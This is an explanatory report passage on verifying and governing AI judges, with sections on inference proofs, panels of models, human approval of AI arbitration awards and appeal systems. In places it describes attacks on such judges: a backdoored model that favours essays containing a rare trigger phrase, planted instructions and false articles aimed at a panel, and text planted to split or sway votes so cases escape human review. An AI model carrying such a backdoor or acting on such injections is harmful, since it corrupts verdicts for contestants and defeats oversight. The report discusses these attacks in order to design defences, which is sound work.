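A re-run requires a copy of the weights, which many developers keep secret. Hardware attestation avoids the need for a copy by using a processor with a secret key installed by its manufacturer. The processor hashes the judging software and weights as they load, then signs the hash. A contestant can check the signature and compare the hash with the one published before the contest. The signed report must also cover the submission and the verdict, or it shows only that the right software was present. As *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out, attestation is fast but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the security of the protected area where the software runs.

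A cryptographic proof does not require trust in the chip. The operator commits to the weights and the intermediate results, then proves that each step of the calculation follows from the last. Most of a language model's computation consists of very long sums. The sumcheck technique lets a verifier check a sum of about a million terms in 20 rounds, each with a random challenge the operator cannot predict. A false total has only a tiny chance of passing.

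These proofs used to be impractically slow. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, but newer systems prove many tokens at once. The speeds below come from Xia and colleagues and from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. All are for a single graphics processor, though not the same type.

| System | Model size | Tokens proved per second |
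|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2.6 |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 |
| Attestable (2026) | 31 billion | 53 |
| FlashProve, from Anthropic (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 |

Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token request, which is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Each proof costs about 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving all 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts tests would cost about $48,000 and occupy one processor for 803 days, or 100 processors for about eight days. Proving a random 1% would cost about $480.

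Sable's proofs can leak information about the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. Each proof of a 4,096-token request is about 135 megabytes. The proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because exact proofs don't work when rounding varies. In one test, this version's preferred next token matched the original model's 86.3% of the time. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. An operator would need to run its acceptance tests on the whole-number version, since that version would do the judging.

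FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, which can follow at most about 1,000 tokens of text. That could be enough for a judge that reads a short post and answers "keep" or "remove", but not for one that reasons at length before deciding. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and Solberg notes that a reply cut short would still pass as a shorter reply.

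Checking only part of the computation is much faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a model's calculations took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. After committing, the operator reveals a small selection of the intermediate values. Such spot checks can deter repeated cheating but are less suited to ruling out a single false verdict.

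### Public rules and secret rules

Publishing a rubric before the contest lets contestants object to it in time, but it also lets them tailor their work to it. If citing three sources earns two marks, students will cite three sources whether or not they help the argument. Publishing the entire judge makes this worse, because a contestant can test drafts on an exact copy until one scores well. The simulated attacker in the Jev tests could query the model only 100 times per case, but someone with a private copy can query it without limit.

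Hall argues that a judge has to be predictable but not perfect, because traders can allow for its known weaknesses. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* argues that fixing the judge in advance makes dispute votes harder to manipulate, but warns that a model's mistakes follow patterns people can learn and exploit. Hall's argument works only if traders cannot influence what the judge reads, and Hall accepts that someone might plant a story in a small news outlet.

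Commit and reveal keeps a rubric secret at first, but students see it too late to object, and the board cannot keep it secret for the next exam. A board could instead publish the criteria, hide the exact weights and have an outside examiner approve the full rubric in advance. It could also commit to several rubrics of similar difficulty and draw one by public lottery after the exam, so that students could prepare for the subject but not for a particular rubric.

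### Repairs during a season

A strict freeze would have forced the Massachusetts contractor to keep using its faulty essay-scoring system after a teacher noticed the errors. It would also leave an AI judge vulnerable to any new form of prompt injection that contestants discovered during the season.

Replacing the model can change individual verdicts, so contestants judged before and after the switch may face different standards, possibly with no gain in accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared four successive versions of MiniMax's model and found no reliable improvement in accuracy from one release to the next.

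Operators can set the rules for repairs when they freeze the judge. The rules should define what counts as a fault, require the new version to pass the same acceptance tests, and require a new hash before it makes any decisions. They should also specify whether the change applies only from the next round or to everyone. Re-marking everyone treats contestants equally, but it may take away places or prizes already awarded. Whoever can declare a fault regains some of the power the freeze took away, so the operator should not make that decision alone.

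### Bias in the frozen judge

A frozen AI judge keeps any bias it had when it was frozen. If an operator froze a model that favours its own answers, published its hash and proved that it produced every verdict, the model would still favour its own answers.

An operator can also choose a biased judge on purpose. If it knows who will compete, it can try hundreds of prompts on their earlier work and commit to the one that most favours its preferred contestant. Baumann and colleagues' results suggest that such a search would often succeed. Every later check would still confirm that the operator had followed its own rules. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the configuration in advance and reporting every combination tried, but an operator could hide its trials. It would be safer for an independent body to draw the prompt at random from several that have passed acceptance testing.

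A developer could also train a model to favour any essay that contains a particular rare phrase. The model would behave normally in acceptance tests and on test cases planted during the contest, unless one of them contained the phrase. An investigator might find evidence of this in the training data or the developer's records, but could not learn about either from a hash of the finished weights.

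## Panels of AI judges

A biased judge does less damage on a panel than when deciding alone. Figure skating and gymnastics, where marks depend on judgment, use panels for this reason. A fixer has to corrupt several judges, and honest mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. AI judges can vote in panels too, but language models tend to make the same mistakes, so extra votes add much less protection than they seem to.

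### Trimmed scores and random selection in figure skating

Until 2002, a figure skater won if five of the nine judges placed her first, however low the other four placed her. This rule protects well against a corrupt minority but gives a corrupt majority complete control. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, recounts that five judges at the 2002 Winter Olympics allegedly agreed in advance to put a Russian pair first. The French judge said that her national federation had pressed her to support the Russians in exchange for a vote for French ice dancers, though she later withdrew the statement.

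The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, then switched to a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest. Suppose five judges give 9.0, 9.1, 9.2, 9.3 and 9.4. The ordinary and trimmed means are both 9.2. If the judge who gave 9.0 gives 10 instead, the ordinary mean rises to 9.4 and the trimmed mean to 9.3. Trimming discards the 10 but now counts the 9.4, so a dishonest judge keeps some influence.

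The ISU also had a computer pick nine of 12 judges at random and ignore the other three, according to Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance*. A corrupt group could no longer be sure that all its votes would count. The ISU stopped revealing which judge gave which mark, so that a judge could secretly break a corrupt bargain. Both changes had drawbacks. At the 2006 World Championships, the silver and bronze medallists in pairs would have swapped places if every judge's marks had counted, and anonymity kept outsiders from checking individual judges.

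To see whether the reforms worked, Zitzewitz compared skaters' marks with and without a judge from their own country on the panel. The advantage of having a compatriot grew by about 20% after the marks became anonymous, although the increase was not statistically significant. The advantage appeared only in marks that required judgment. The fixed points for difficulty did not change when a compatriot was judging, which suggests that skaters were not simply attempting harder programmes.

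Before the scandal, a compatriot judge raised a skater's mark by about three times as much as each of the other judges did, so on a panel of eight, the other seven together contributed about 70% of the skater's advantage. Vote trading would produce this pattern. Trimming extreme marks cannot remove the advantage, because when most of the panel favors the same skater, no mark stands out.

At the 2026 Winter Olympics, the French ice dancers Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron beat the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates by 1.43 points (Michigan Public, 2026). Newsday (2026) reported that the French judge had put her compatriots almost eight points ahead in the free dance, and that the Americans would have won without her scores. The ISU replied that judges' scores normally vary and that it had full confidence in the scores. The reversal alone does not prove bias, because removing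 an honest judge could also change the winner of such a close contest, but it does show that one judge can have enough influence to decide a gold medal even after the extreme scores are trimmed.

### National bias in gymnastics

*National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) covers 21 competitions. In men's artistic gymnastics, judges gave leading finalists from their own country an average bonus of 0.06 to 0.15 points, depending on the apparatus. They did not mark down those gymnasts' closest rivals. Removing all marks that judges had given to compatriots changed the ranking in 42% of all-around finals, but changed the medallists in only one final.

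Organisers could usually keep the gymnasts' compatriots off the panel in finals on a single apparatus, but all-around finals needed too many judges for this. Heiniger and Mercier recommended dropping more of the extreme marks in those finals, or even using the median. In response, the technical coordinator of the sport's governing body proposed dropping the two highest and two lowest marks in every discipline except trampoline, which already used the median. Heiniger and Mercier advised against larger panels, which might bring in less accurate judges and create more opportunities to trade votes.

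### Majority votes in theory and in a test

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such judges, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

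*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested a panel of three language models on 1,189 settled questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Each model read the same set of up to ten web sources, answered yes or no, and stated its confidence. In one version, the models then voted. In another, each model first read the other two models' reasoning and could change its answer before the vote.

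| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 81.24% |
| Small OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after debate | 76.11% |

If the models' mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. The best voting method beat DeepSeek alone by one percentage point, or 12 questions. Each of the three models was small or is now old, so today's best models might score higher.

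The study's figures do not support Kota's explanation for the poor result after debate, which is that confident but mistaken models persuaded the others. The models changed only 88 answers after reading one another's reasoning, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Most of the gap existed before they exchanged any reasoning. When all three models agreed, they were right 88.3% of the time in the version without debate, but only 80.2% of the time in the first round of the debate version. Some other difference between the versions, perhaps in the prompts, probably explains most of the gap.

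### Why correlated errors remove most of the gain

In Kota's test, the error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means that two models' mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

Suppose three AI judges, each right 80% of the time, decide by majority vote. On 60% of questions, something they have in common leads them all to the same answer, and on the rest they err independently. Their error correlation is then 0.6, and the majority is right 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 89.6% = 83.8% of the time. That is less than four percentage points better than a single judge, compared with almost ten if the judges always erred independently.

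Kota's panel gained even less because two models sometimes made the same mistake and outvoted the third, which was right. If three independent judges are each right 82% of the time, the majority in a 2–1 split is also right 82% of the time. In Kota's test, the majority in these splits was right only 57.8% of the time.

Statisticians express this loss as a number of effective votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is their average error correlation. Kota's three models had an average correlation of 0.6, so they were worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.4 independent votes. This number measures how much evidence the votes contain but does not by itself predict the panel's accuracy.

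Newer and better models have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models averaged 92% accuracy, and their majority vote reached 93.3%. Their error correlation was 0.56, so their three votes, too, were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. On 300 pairs from a set about safety, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, below the models' average of 71%.

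Adding more judges of the same kind helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine older models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At the judges' average correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only about 2.6 (1/0.39). Ambiguous questions do not fully explain the result, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of human annotators agreed.

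Some shared errors come from shared evidence. One of Kota's questions was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered no. Models that searched separately might have found the answer. However, separate searches would not help with errors that come from training. Developers train models on much of the same public text with similar methods, so models can misread the same evidence in the same way.

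### Shared weaknesses to manipulation

Nobody tried to manipulate the judges in Kota's test, but an attacker can look for text that exploits a weakness the models share. Suppose a planted instruction works on each of three models 10% of the time. If the models fail independently, it works on at least two of them only 2.8% of the time. If they all fail on the same wordings, the figure stays at 10%, and an attacker who can test wordings in advance will pick one that works on all three. Panels of different models did better than individual defences in one study in Al Masoud and colleagues' survey. Panels can therefore help, but they help less when the models share more weaknesses.

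A false article can mislead the whole panel even if it contains no hidden instructions. Kota's three models all read the same sources, so one planted story would have reached all of them.

The average correlation between judges' votes does not always reveal a shared weakness. Hossain and colleagues simulated one in a panel of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each. Some of these judges tended to favour answers in certain positions. The researchers changed the answer key so that the majority was wrong on some questions where the position-biased judges had agreed. When they did this for 20% of the questions, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The panel appeared to be worth 6.0 votes instead of 3.4, although its verdicts had become less reliable. An operator therefore also needs to test whether particular groups of models fail together.

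### Disagreement as a warning

A vote can help identify the cases that need a person, even when it does little to improve accuracy. Kota divided the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average stated confidence was above the median of 0.91.

| Vote | Confidence | Questions | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | High | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous | Low | 415 | 75.42% |
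| Split | High | 46 | 56.52% |
| Split | Low | 165 | 58.18% |

An operator that accepted only the unanimous, confident answers would have settled 47% of the questions automatically, with 12 wrong answers, and left the other 626 questions for people to decide. Kota set the confidence threshold using the same questions, so accuracy could be lower on new ones.

Sending only split votes to a person would have saved a lot of work but missed 114 of the majority's 203 wrong answers, because those votes were unanimous. Kohli also found that the nine models were wrong on 9.1% of the questions where they all agreed, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

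Interested parties can also exploit the rule for sending cases to a human reviewer. Someone who expects to lose could plant text that changes one model's vote, which would split the panel and delay the result. Planted text that makes the models sound more confident could keep a wrong verdict from reaching the reviewer.

### Designing an AI panel

An operator should choose models from different developers, mainly so that no single developer controls a majority. Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. In Kohli's test, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for models from the same developer.

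Mixing strong and weak models can make a panel's votes more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on the first set of answers. But the panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, and small models are often easier to manipulate. An operator should therefore compare possible panels with each other and with the best single model on cases with known answers.

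Whoever picks the panel can also bias it. Zitzewitz found that national skating federations tended to choose the judges who had favoured their compatriots most, while ski jumping's central body chose those who had favoured them least. In 2026 the International Skating Union announced that it would use ratings of judges' accuracy, consistency and fairness when appointing panels for the World Championships, Golden Skate reported. For an AI panel, an independent body could approve a pool of models and leave the final selection to a public lottery.

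The lottery for judges should take place after submissions close. Suppose the pool contains nine models and a contestant has found text that fools three of them. If the contestant knows that those three will judge, the attack succeeds every time. If the lottery draws three of the nine, a majority of the panel will be vulnerable in 19 of 84 possible draws, or 23%. Contestants competing directly should face the same panel, since some models mark more harshly than others.

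The models should vote before they see one another's answers. Mercier and Heiniger (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, cite a study in which gymnastics judges who could see the rest of the panel's marks adjusted their own towards them. Discussion can help when a model can check each step of an argument. Kota cites an experiment in which debate raised arithmetic accuracy from about 70% to 95%. An operator that wants a debate can record the independent votes first and send the case to a person if the debate changes the verdict.

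When AI judges give numerical marks, taking the median limits how far one manipulated model can shift the result. If the marks differ widely, the case should go to a person, as it would after a split vote.

A person should also check a random sample of the unanimous, confident verdicts, because the judges won't disagree when they all make the same mistake. At the error rate in Kota's test, about three verdicts in a sample of 150 would be wrong.

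## Human approval before a decision becomes final

Some operators have a person approve every verdict an AI judge reaches, however confident the model is. Approval protects the parties only if that person can spot a wrong verdict and is free to change it. Requiring approval also creates a risk that someone will bribe the approver to fix the outcome.

### The AI arbitrator

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes. It handles only cases decided from documents, without a hearing. The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards, according to its *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025).

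The current procedure comes from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and the explanation on its website, *AI Arbitrator*:

1. The claimant files the case and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fee and the human arbitrator's pay. If the other party does not agree to use the AI arbitrator, the claimant gets the money back and the case follows the AAA's ordinary process.
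2. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider nothing else.
3. The AI summarises the claims, evidence and law, and both parties check the summaries and comment on them.
4. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The arbitrator has to disclose any conflict of interest.
5. The AI sets out the key issues and analyses them. The human arbitrator can correct this work.
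6. The AI drafts an award. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs it.

Having the parties check the summaries is a useful safeguard because they know the case best and have opposing interests. A contractor will notice if the AI has overlooked an invoice. But the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. If the AI summarises a clause about delays correctly and then applies it to the wrong delay, only the human arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award is final.

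It is odd that the AI picks the person who will check its work. If it considered how arbitrators had treated earlier drafts, it could come to favour the least critical arbitrators. There is no public evidence that this happens, but choosing at random from the qualified arbitrators would rule it out.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says on its website that its AI tool "does not make case decisions on its own", while under its rules both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. An earlier version of that clause described the human as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the decision, and the current version adds "revising as needed". The addition makes the arbitrator's power to change the decision explicit, but it doesn't show how often arbitrators will use it.

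### Cases, costs and expansion

By March 2026, four months after its launch, the AI arbitrator had produced no awards, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm attributes this partly to the need for both parties to agree. A company that expects to lose may also prefer a slower process. No later count of cases is public, nor are figures on how often arbitrators edit the drafts.

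The AAA's website says that the tool resolves cases 20–25% faster and costs 35–45% less. *Understanding the AAA AI Arbitrator* (American Arbitration Association, 2025) gave almost the same figures before the launch and attributed them to "early testing", so they are not evidence of savings in real disputes. The AAA has also projected that a case that usually takes 60 to 75 days will take 30 to 45 (Akin Gump, *International Arbitration*, 2026). That is a cut of 40–50%, about twice the figure on the website.

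The rules allow much more time than the AAA projects. The response to the claim and the three rounds of submissions that follow can each take ten business days, and the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. These periods total 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the time for comments. The AAA's projection therefore depends on the parties filing early.

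The human arbitrator may have very little time. Five business days could be enough for a simple dispute over one invoice, but the $2,500 fee limits how many hours the arbitrator is paid for. The rules do not say how the AAA divides the fee. If the AAA kept $1,000 and the arbitrator charged $300 an hour, the remaining $1,500 would pay for five hours to read both sides' documents, check the analysis and correct the award.

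The AAA promised to extend its AI arbitrator to other industries and larger claims in 2026. Its technology chief said that disputes between insurers and healthcare providers would come next (LawNext, *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes*, 2025). In March 2026 the tool still handled only construction disputes, and the AAA expected to expand it later that year (American Arbitration Association, *AAA Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator*, 2026).

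An insurer that brought hundreds of similar cases would soon learn which arbitrators tend to change drafts in its opponents' favour. Under the current rules, a party can object to an arbitrator for reasons such as bias or lack of diligence, and the AAA "will remove" the arbitrator. The rules do not require anyone to decide first whether the objection is justified. The AAA should add a requirement to decide this before it admits parties with so many cases.

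Another risk comes from the Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched in March. It lets one party submit its side of a construction dispute and see a simulated decision, produced with the same reasoning and analysis as the AI arbitrator's. A party could keep rewriting its case until the simulated decision improved, then file that version. The main protection against this is the human arbitrator, who may not be persuaded by text that exploits a weakness in the model. This protection depends on the arbitrator reading the submissions as well as the AI's account of them.

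### How often people accept wrong advice

People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when they would have decided correctly without it. Some of the clearest measurements of this tendency, called automation bias, come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays after seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of those suggested ratings wrong.

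| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Training people to use AI may not be enough to make them catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given advice with errors planted in three of the cases scored 73.3%.

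Neither experiment involved arbitrators, who usually have more time and have to give reasons. But both contained far more errors than a good AI judge would make, and a reviewer who has approved 50 sound drafts in a row may read the next one less carefully. A survey in the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) found that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it more than those who don't. They may have good reasons, but that trust could also lead them to check its work less.

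Human review can even make verdicts less accurate overall. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct verdicts that the reviewer wrongly changes, then:

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

If an AI judge is wrong in 5% of cases, and a human reviewer corrects 40% of those errors but wrongly overturns 3% of the correct verdicts, the final error rate is 5.85%, which is worse than the AI alone. The reviewer leaves 3% of all cases wrong and makes another 2.85% wrong. As AI judges become more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct verdicts that they could overturn by mistake.

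### Two arbitrators accused of delegating to AI

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of the video game store Steam asked a federal court to cancel an arbitration award in favour of Valve, which owns Steam. He argued, among other grounds, that the arbitrator, Michael Saydah, had left the decision to AI. According to Reynolds in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, Saydah had issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays.

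The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes the evidence from LaPaglia's lawyers, who pointed to unsourced statements in the award that did not appear in the record, such as a claim that the gaming platform Roblox had done well with horror elements. A law clerk also asked ChatGPT about a paragraph of the award, and it answered that the awkward phrasing and repetition suggested AI. This evidence is weak because people also write awkwardly and add facts from memory, and ChatGPT cannot reliably recognise AI-written text. Valve replied that the chatbot's opinion of one paragraph was the only evidence LaPaglia had offered.

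The US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* on 9 December 2025 without considering the allegation that the arbitrator, Saydah, had used AI. The court could hear this kind of dispute only if more than $75,000 was at stake, but the arbitration award was for $0 and LaPaglia had sought at most $9,800 in damages. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June 2025. No appeal against the dismissal has come to light, so the award stands, and nobody has established whether Saydah used AI.

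In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award, concluding that the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, had improperly delegated his decision-making. He had dismissed a medical clinic's claim for about C$1.2 million as too late. Every legal authority in the award was fictitious, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review that he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check.

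Jeanniot's signature was therefore no evidence that he had checked the text above it. The invented cases were enough to show that he had used AI, so the court did not need an expert. There would be no such evidence if an arbitrator signed an AI draft with genuine citations. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such obvious mistakes.

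American courts may be less willing to intervene. The law professor David Horton doubts that an invented citation would be enough for them to overturn an award, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Parties who choose the AAA's AI arbitrator have also agreed to let AI make the preliminary decision, so they would have little basis for objecting that it did. According to Law360 (2025), they will probably argue instead about whether the human arbitrator exercised independent judgment.

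### Offside alerts and Iran's disallowed goal

A referee has much less time than an arbitrator. In the 93rd minute of Iran's match against Egypt at the 2026 World Cup, Shoja Khalilzadeh scored a goal that looked like it would take Iran to the knockout stage for the first time, but officials disallowed it for a marginal offside. In *Algorithmic Refereeing at the 2026 World Cup*, Anisi (2026) uses the case to argue that a referee can keep formal authority over a decision while losing the practical freedom to overrule a machine.

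Football's laws give the referee "full authority" and allow technology only to assist, but Anisi argues that offside alerts put pressure on the referee to agree. At the 2022 World Cup, an alert went to a video official, who passed it on to the referee. In 2026, according to Anisi, alerts about a player's position went straight to the referee's earpiece while a three-dimensional picture of the players appeared on the stadium screens. A referee who disagreed would have to do so in front of a crowd that had just seen apparent proof of the offside.

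This is Anisi's description of the alerts, not FIFA's. It also differs from the barrister Thomas Beardsworth's 2025 account, in which a human official verified the computer's result. Even if Anisi is right about the alerts, they do not explain what happened to Iran. According to the article, officials disallowed the goal after a "prolonged VAR review", a check by the video officials. They had time to look at the evidence, and nothing in the article shows that the referee wanted a different decision.

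Human approval is more useful when the person checks something they can judge at least as well as the machine. A person on the pitch cannot judge a margin of a few centimetres better than the cameras can, so more freedom to overrule would not have helped the referee measure the offside. A video official can usefully check whether the software tracked the right player and chose the right touch of the ball. The referee can judge whether a player in an offside position interfered with play, which Anisi says the automated system does not decide.

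### Re-marking a sample of essays

Having a person approve every essay would remove most of the savings from automated marking, so education authorities check only some of them. When Texas introduced its automated scoring system, it planned to have people re-score about a quarter of the answers, The Texas Tribune reported in 2024. These included a random sample and answers with low confidence ratings from the computer.

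Checking low-confidence answers corrects individual marks where the computer is most likely to be wrong. Checking a random sample can reveal errors in answers the computer marked with high confidence, but it does little for any one student. In Massachusetts, people also marked 10% of the essays. If that sample was random, a wrongly scored essay had a 90% chance of going unchecked. Someone who tampered with a single mark would have the same chance of avoiding the check.

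A sample is much more likely to catch a fault that affects many essays. If a fault affects 50 essays, the chance that a random 10% sample misses them all is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The fault in Massachusetts affected far more than 50 essays, but the sample did not expose it before a teacher complained.

The errors may have gone unnoticed among ordinary disagreements between the computer and the human markers. A 10% sample of 750,000 essays contains 75,000. If the computer and the human markers normally differed by two or more points on 2% of those, there would be 1,500 large differences even without a fault, and the 140 or so faulty scores in the sample might not stand out. They would be easier to see if the contractor compared results batch by batch and looked at the largest gaps first.

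A marker who re-scores an essay without seeing the computer's score cannot simply agree with it. This gives re-marking an advantage over approving an AI's draft, where the arbitrator starts from the AI's analysis and has no independent view to compare with it.

### What makes approval effective

The reviewer needs enough time to reach a decision from the evidence. Operators can work out how much by timing people who decide similar cases without AI. If a careful decision takes four hours and reviewers approve the AI's drafts after ten minutes, they are probably checking the writing rather than the verdict. In a live match, the choice is often between a short delay for a video official and no real human check.

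Reviewers need the original evidence, since an AI summary can leave out a document that would change their minds. An arbitrator could read the submissions and write down a provisional result before opening the AI's analysis. This would reduce the AI's influence on the decision, but it would take much of the time the AI was supposed to save. An operator could limit this requirement to a random share of cases and all cases above a certain value.

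Reviewers should not lose money or future work for overruling the AI. A flat fee per case, like the one the AAA charges, can discourage changes because rewriting an award takes longer than signing it. Paying for the extra hours would help, although the operator would need to check that arbitrators were not making needless changes to earn more. The people who assign cases should not see how often each reviewer overrules the AI, but a separate auditor should, because a reviewer who always changes verdicts in favour of the same party may be corrupt.

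The operator should record every draft, every change and the reason for it. The AAA could do this easily, since the AI's draft and the signed award both pass through its system. At present, a losing party may never learn whether the human arbitrator changed a word. The parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the AAA's staff as witnesses, and the AAA decides which stored documents are too confidential to release. The AAA could also publish the share of awards in which the arbitrator changed the winner or the amount, without identifying any case.

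A low override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If arbitrators change 2% of verdicts, the AI may be right 98% of the time, or the arbitrators may be missing most of its errors. To find out, the operator can mix closed cases with wrong draft verdicts into the arbitrators' normal work. If they correct 40 of 50 such drafts, their true detection rate is probably between 66% and 90%. The test should also include correct drafts, so that an arbitrator who changes every verdict does not score well.

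## Challenges and appeals

A person who approves an AI judge's verdicts has to check every case for errors. Appeals leave that search until after the verdict and give it to the losing side, which has the strongest reason to find a mistake. Organisers have to set who may appeal, what fee or penalty applies, who decides the appeal, what evidence counts and the deadline. The table compares these rules in baseball, England's school exams and complaints to online platforms in the EU.

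| | Baseball's ball-strike challenges | Re-marking of England's school exams | Complaints to EU platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | The batter, pitcher or catcher | Usually the school, with the student's consent | The user who posted the item or the one who reported it |
| Cost | The team loses one of its two challenges if it is wrong | A fee, refunded if the grade changes | Nothing |
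| Who decides | A camera system | Another examiner at the same exam board | The platform, which may not rely on software alone |
| Evidence | The measured position of the pitch | The student's original answers and the marking scheme | The item, the complaint and the platform's rules |
| Time limit | About two seconds | Late September, for exams taken in summer | Six months |

### Baseball's challenge system

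In Major League Baseball's 2026 season, the home-plate umpire still called every pitch that the batter let pass, and the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS) reviewed only the calls that players challenged. This reversed the usual arrangement, in which a person reviews the machine's decisions.

A player challenges a call by tapping his cap or helmet, according to the league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026). The team keeps its challenge if the system reverses the call. A team that starts an extra inning with no challenges left gets one. Nobody can appeal the system's ruling. If the system fails to track a pitch, which happened with four of 88,534 pitches during testing in spring 2025, the umpire's call stands and the team keeps its challenge.

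The two-second limit on challenges saves time and makes cheating harder, because it leaves little time for someone watching a screen in the dugout to tell the batter whether to challenge. The league delays its pitch-location data and the television picture that shows the strike zone. It also bans clubs from using their own ball-tracking systems, and umpires can refuse a challenge if they think a teammate helped. Independent testers measure players' heights, and a research institute confirms the measurements, because a batter recorded as shorter than he is would get a smaller strike zone.

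By mid-June, 2,373 of 4,452 challenges had succeeded, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*. Over the full season, 5,686 of 10,557 challenges succeeded, with an average of 4.35 challenges a game, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026).

| Challenger | Success rate to mid-June | Success rate, full season |
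|---|---|---|
| Catchers | 59.4% | 59% |
| Batters | 47.4% | 49% |
| Pitchers | 34.8% | 40% |
| All | 53.3% | 54% |

Catchers have the best view of a pitch because they look straight at the ball as it arrives, while a batter gets a glance from the side and a pitcher stands 60 feet away, according to FanGraphs' *An Early, Nerdy Look At The Challenge System*. Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that batters did better on challenges in the postseason than in the regular season, and that teams challenged more often.

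### When a challenge pays

Let *p* be the chance that the challenge succeeds, *g* the gain if it does, and *c* the value of the challenge the team loses if it fails. The expected gain is *pg* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*c*, so a challenge pays when:

*pg* > (1 − *p*)*c*

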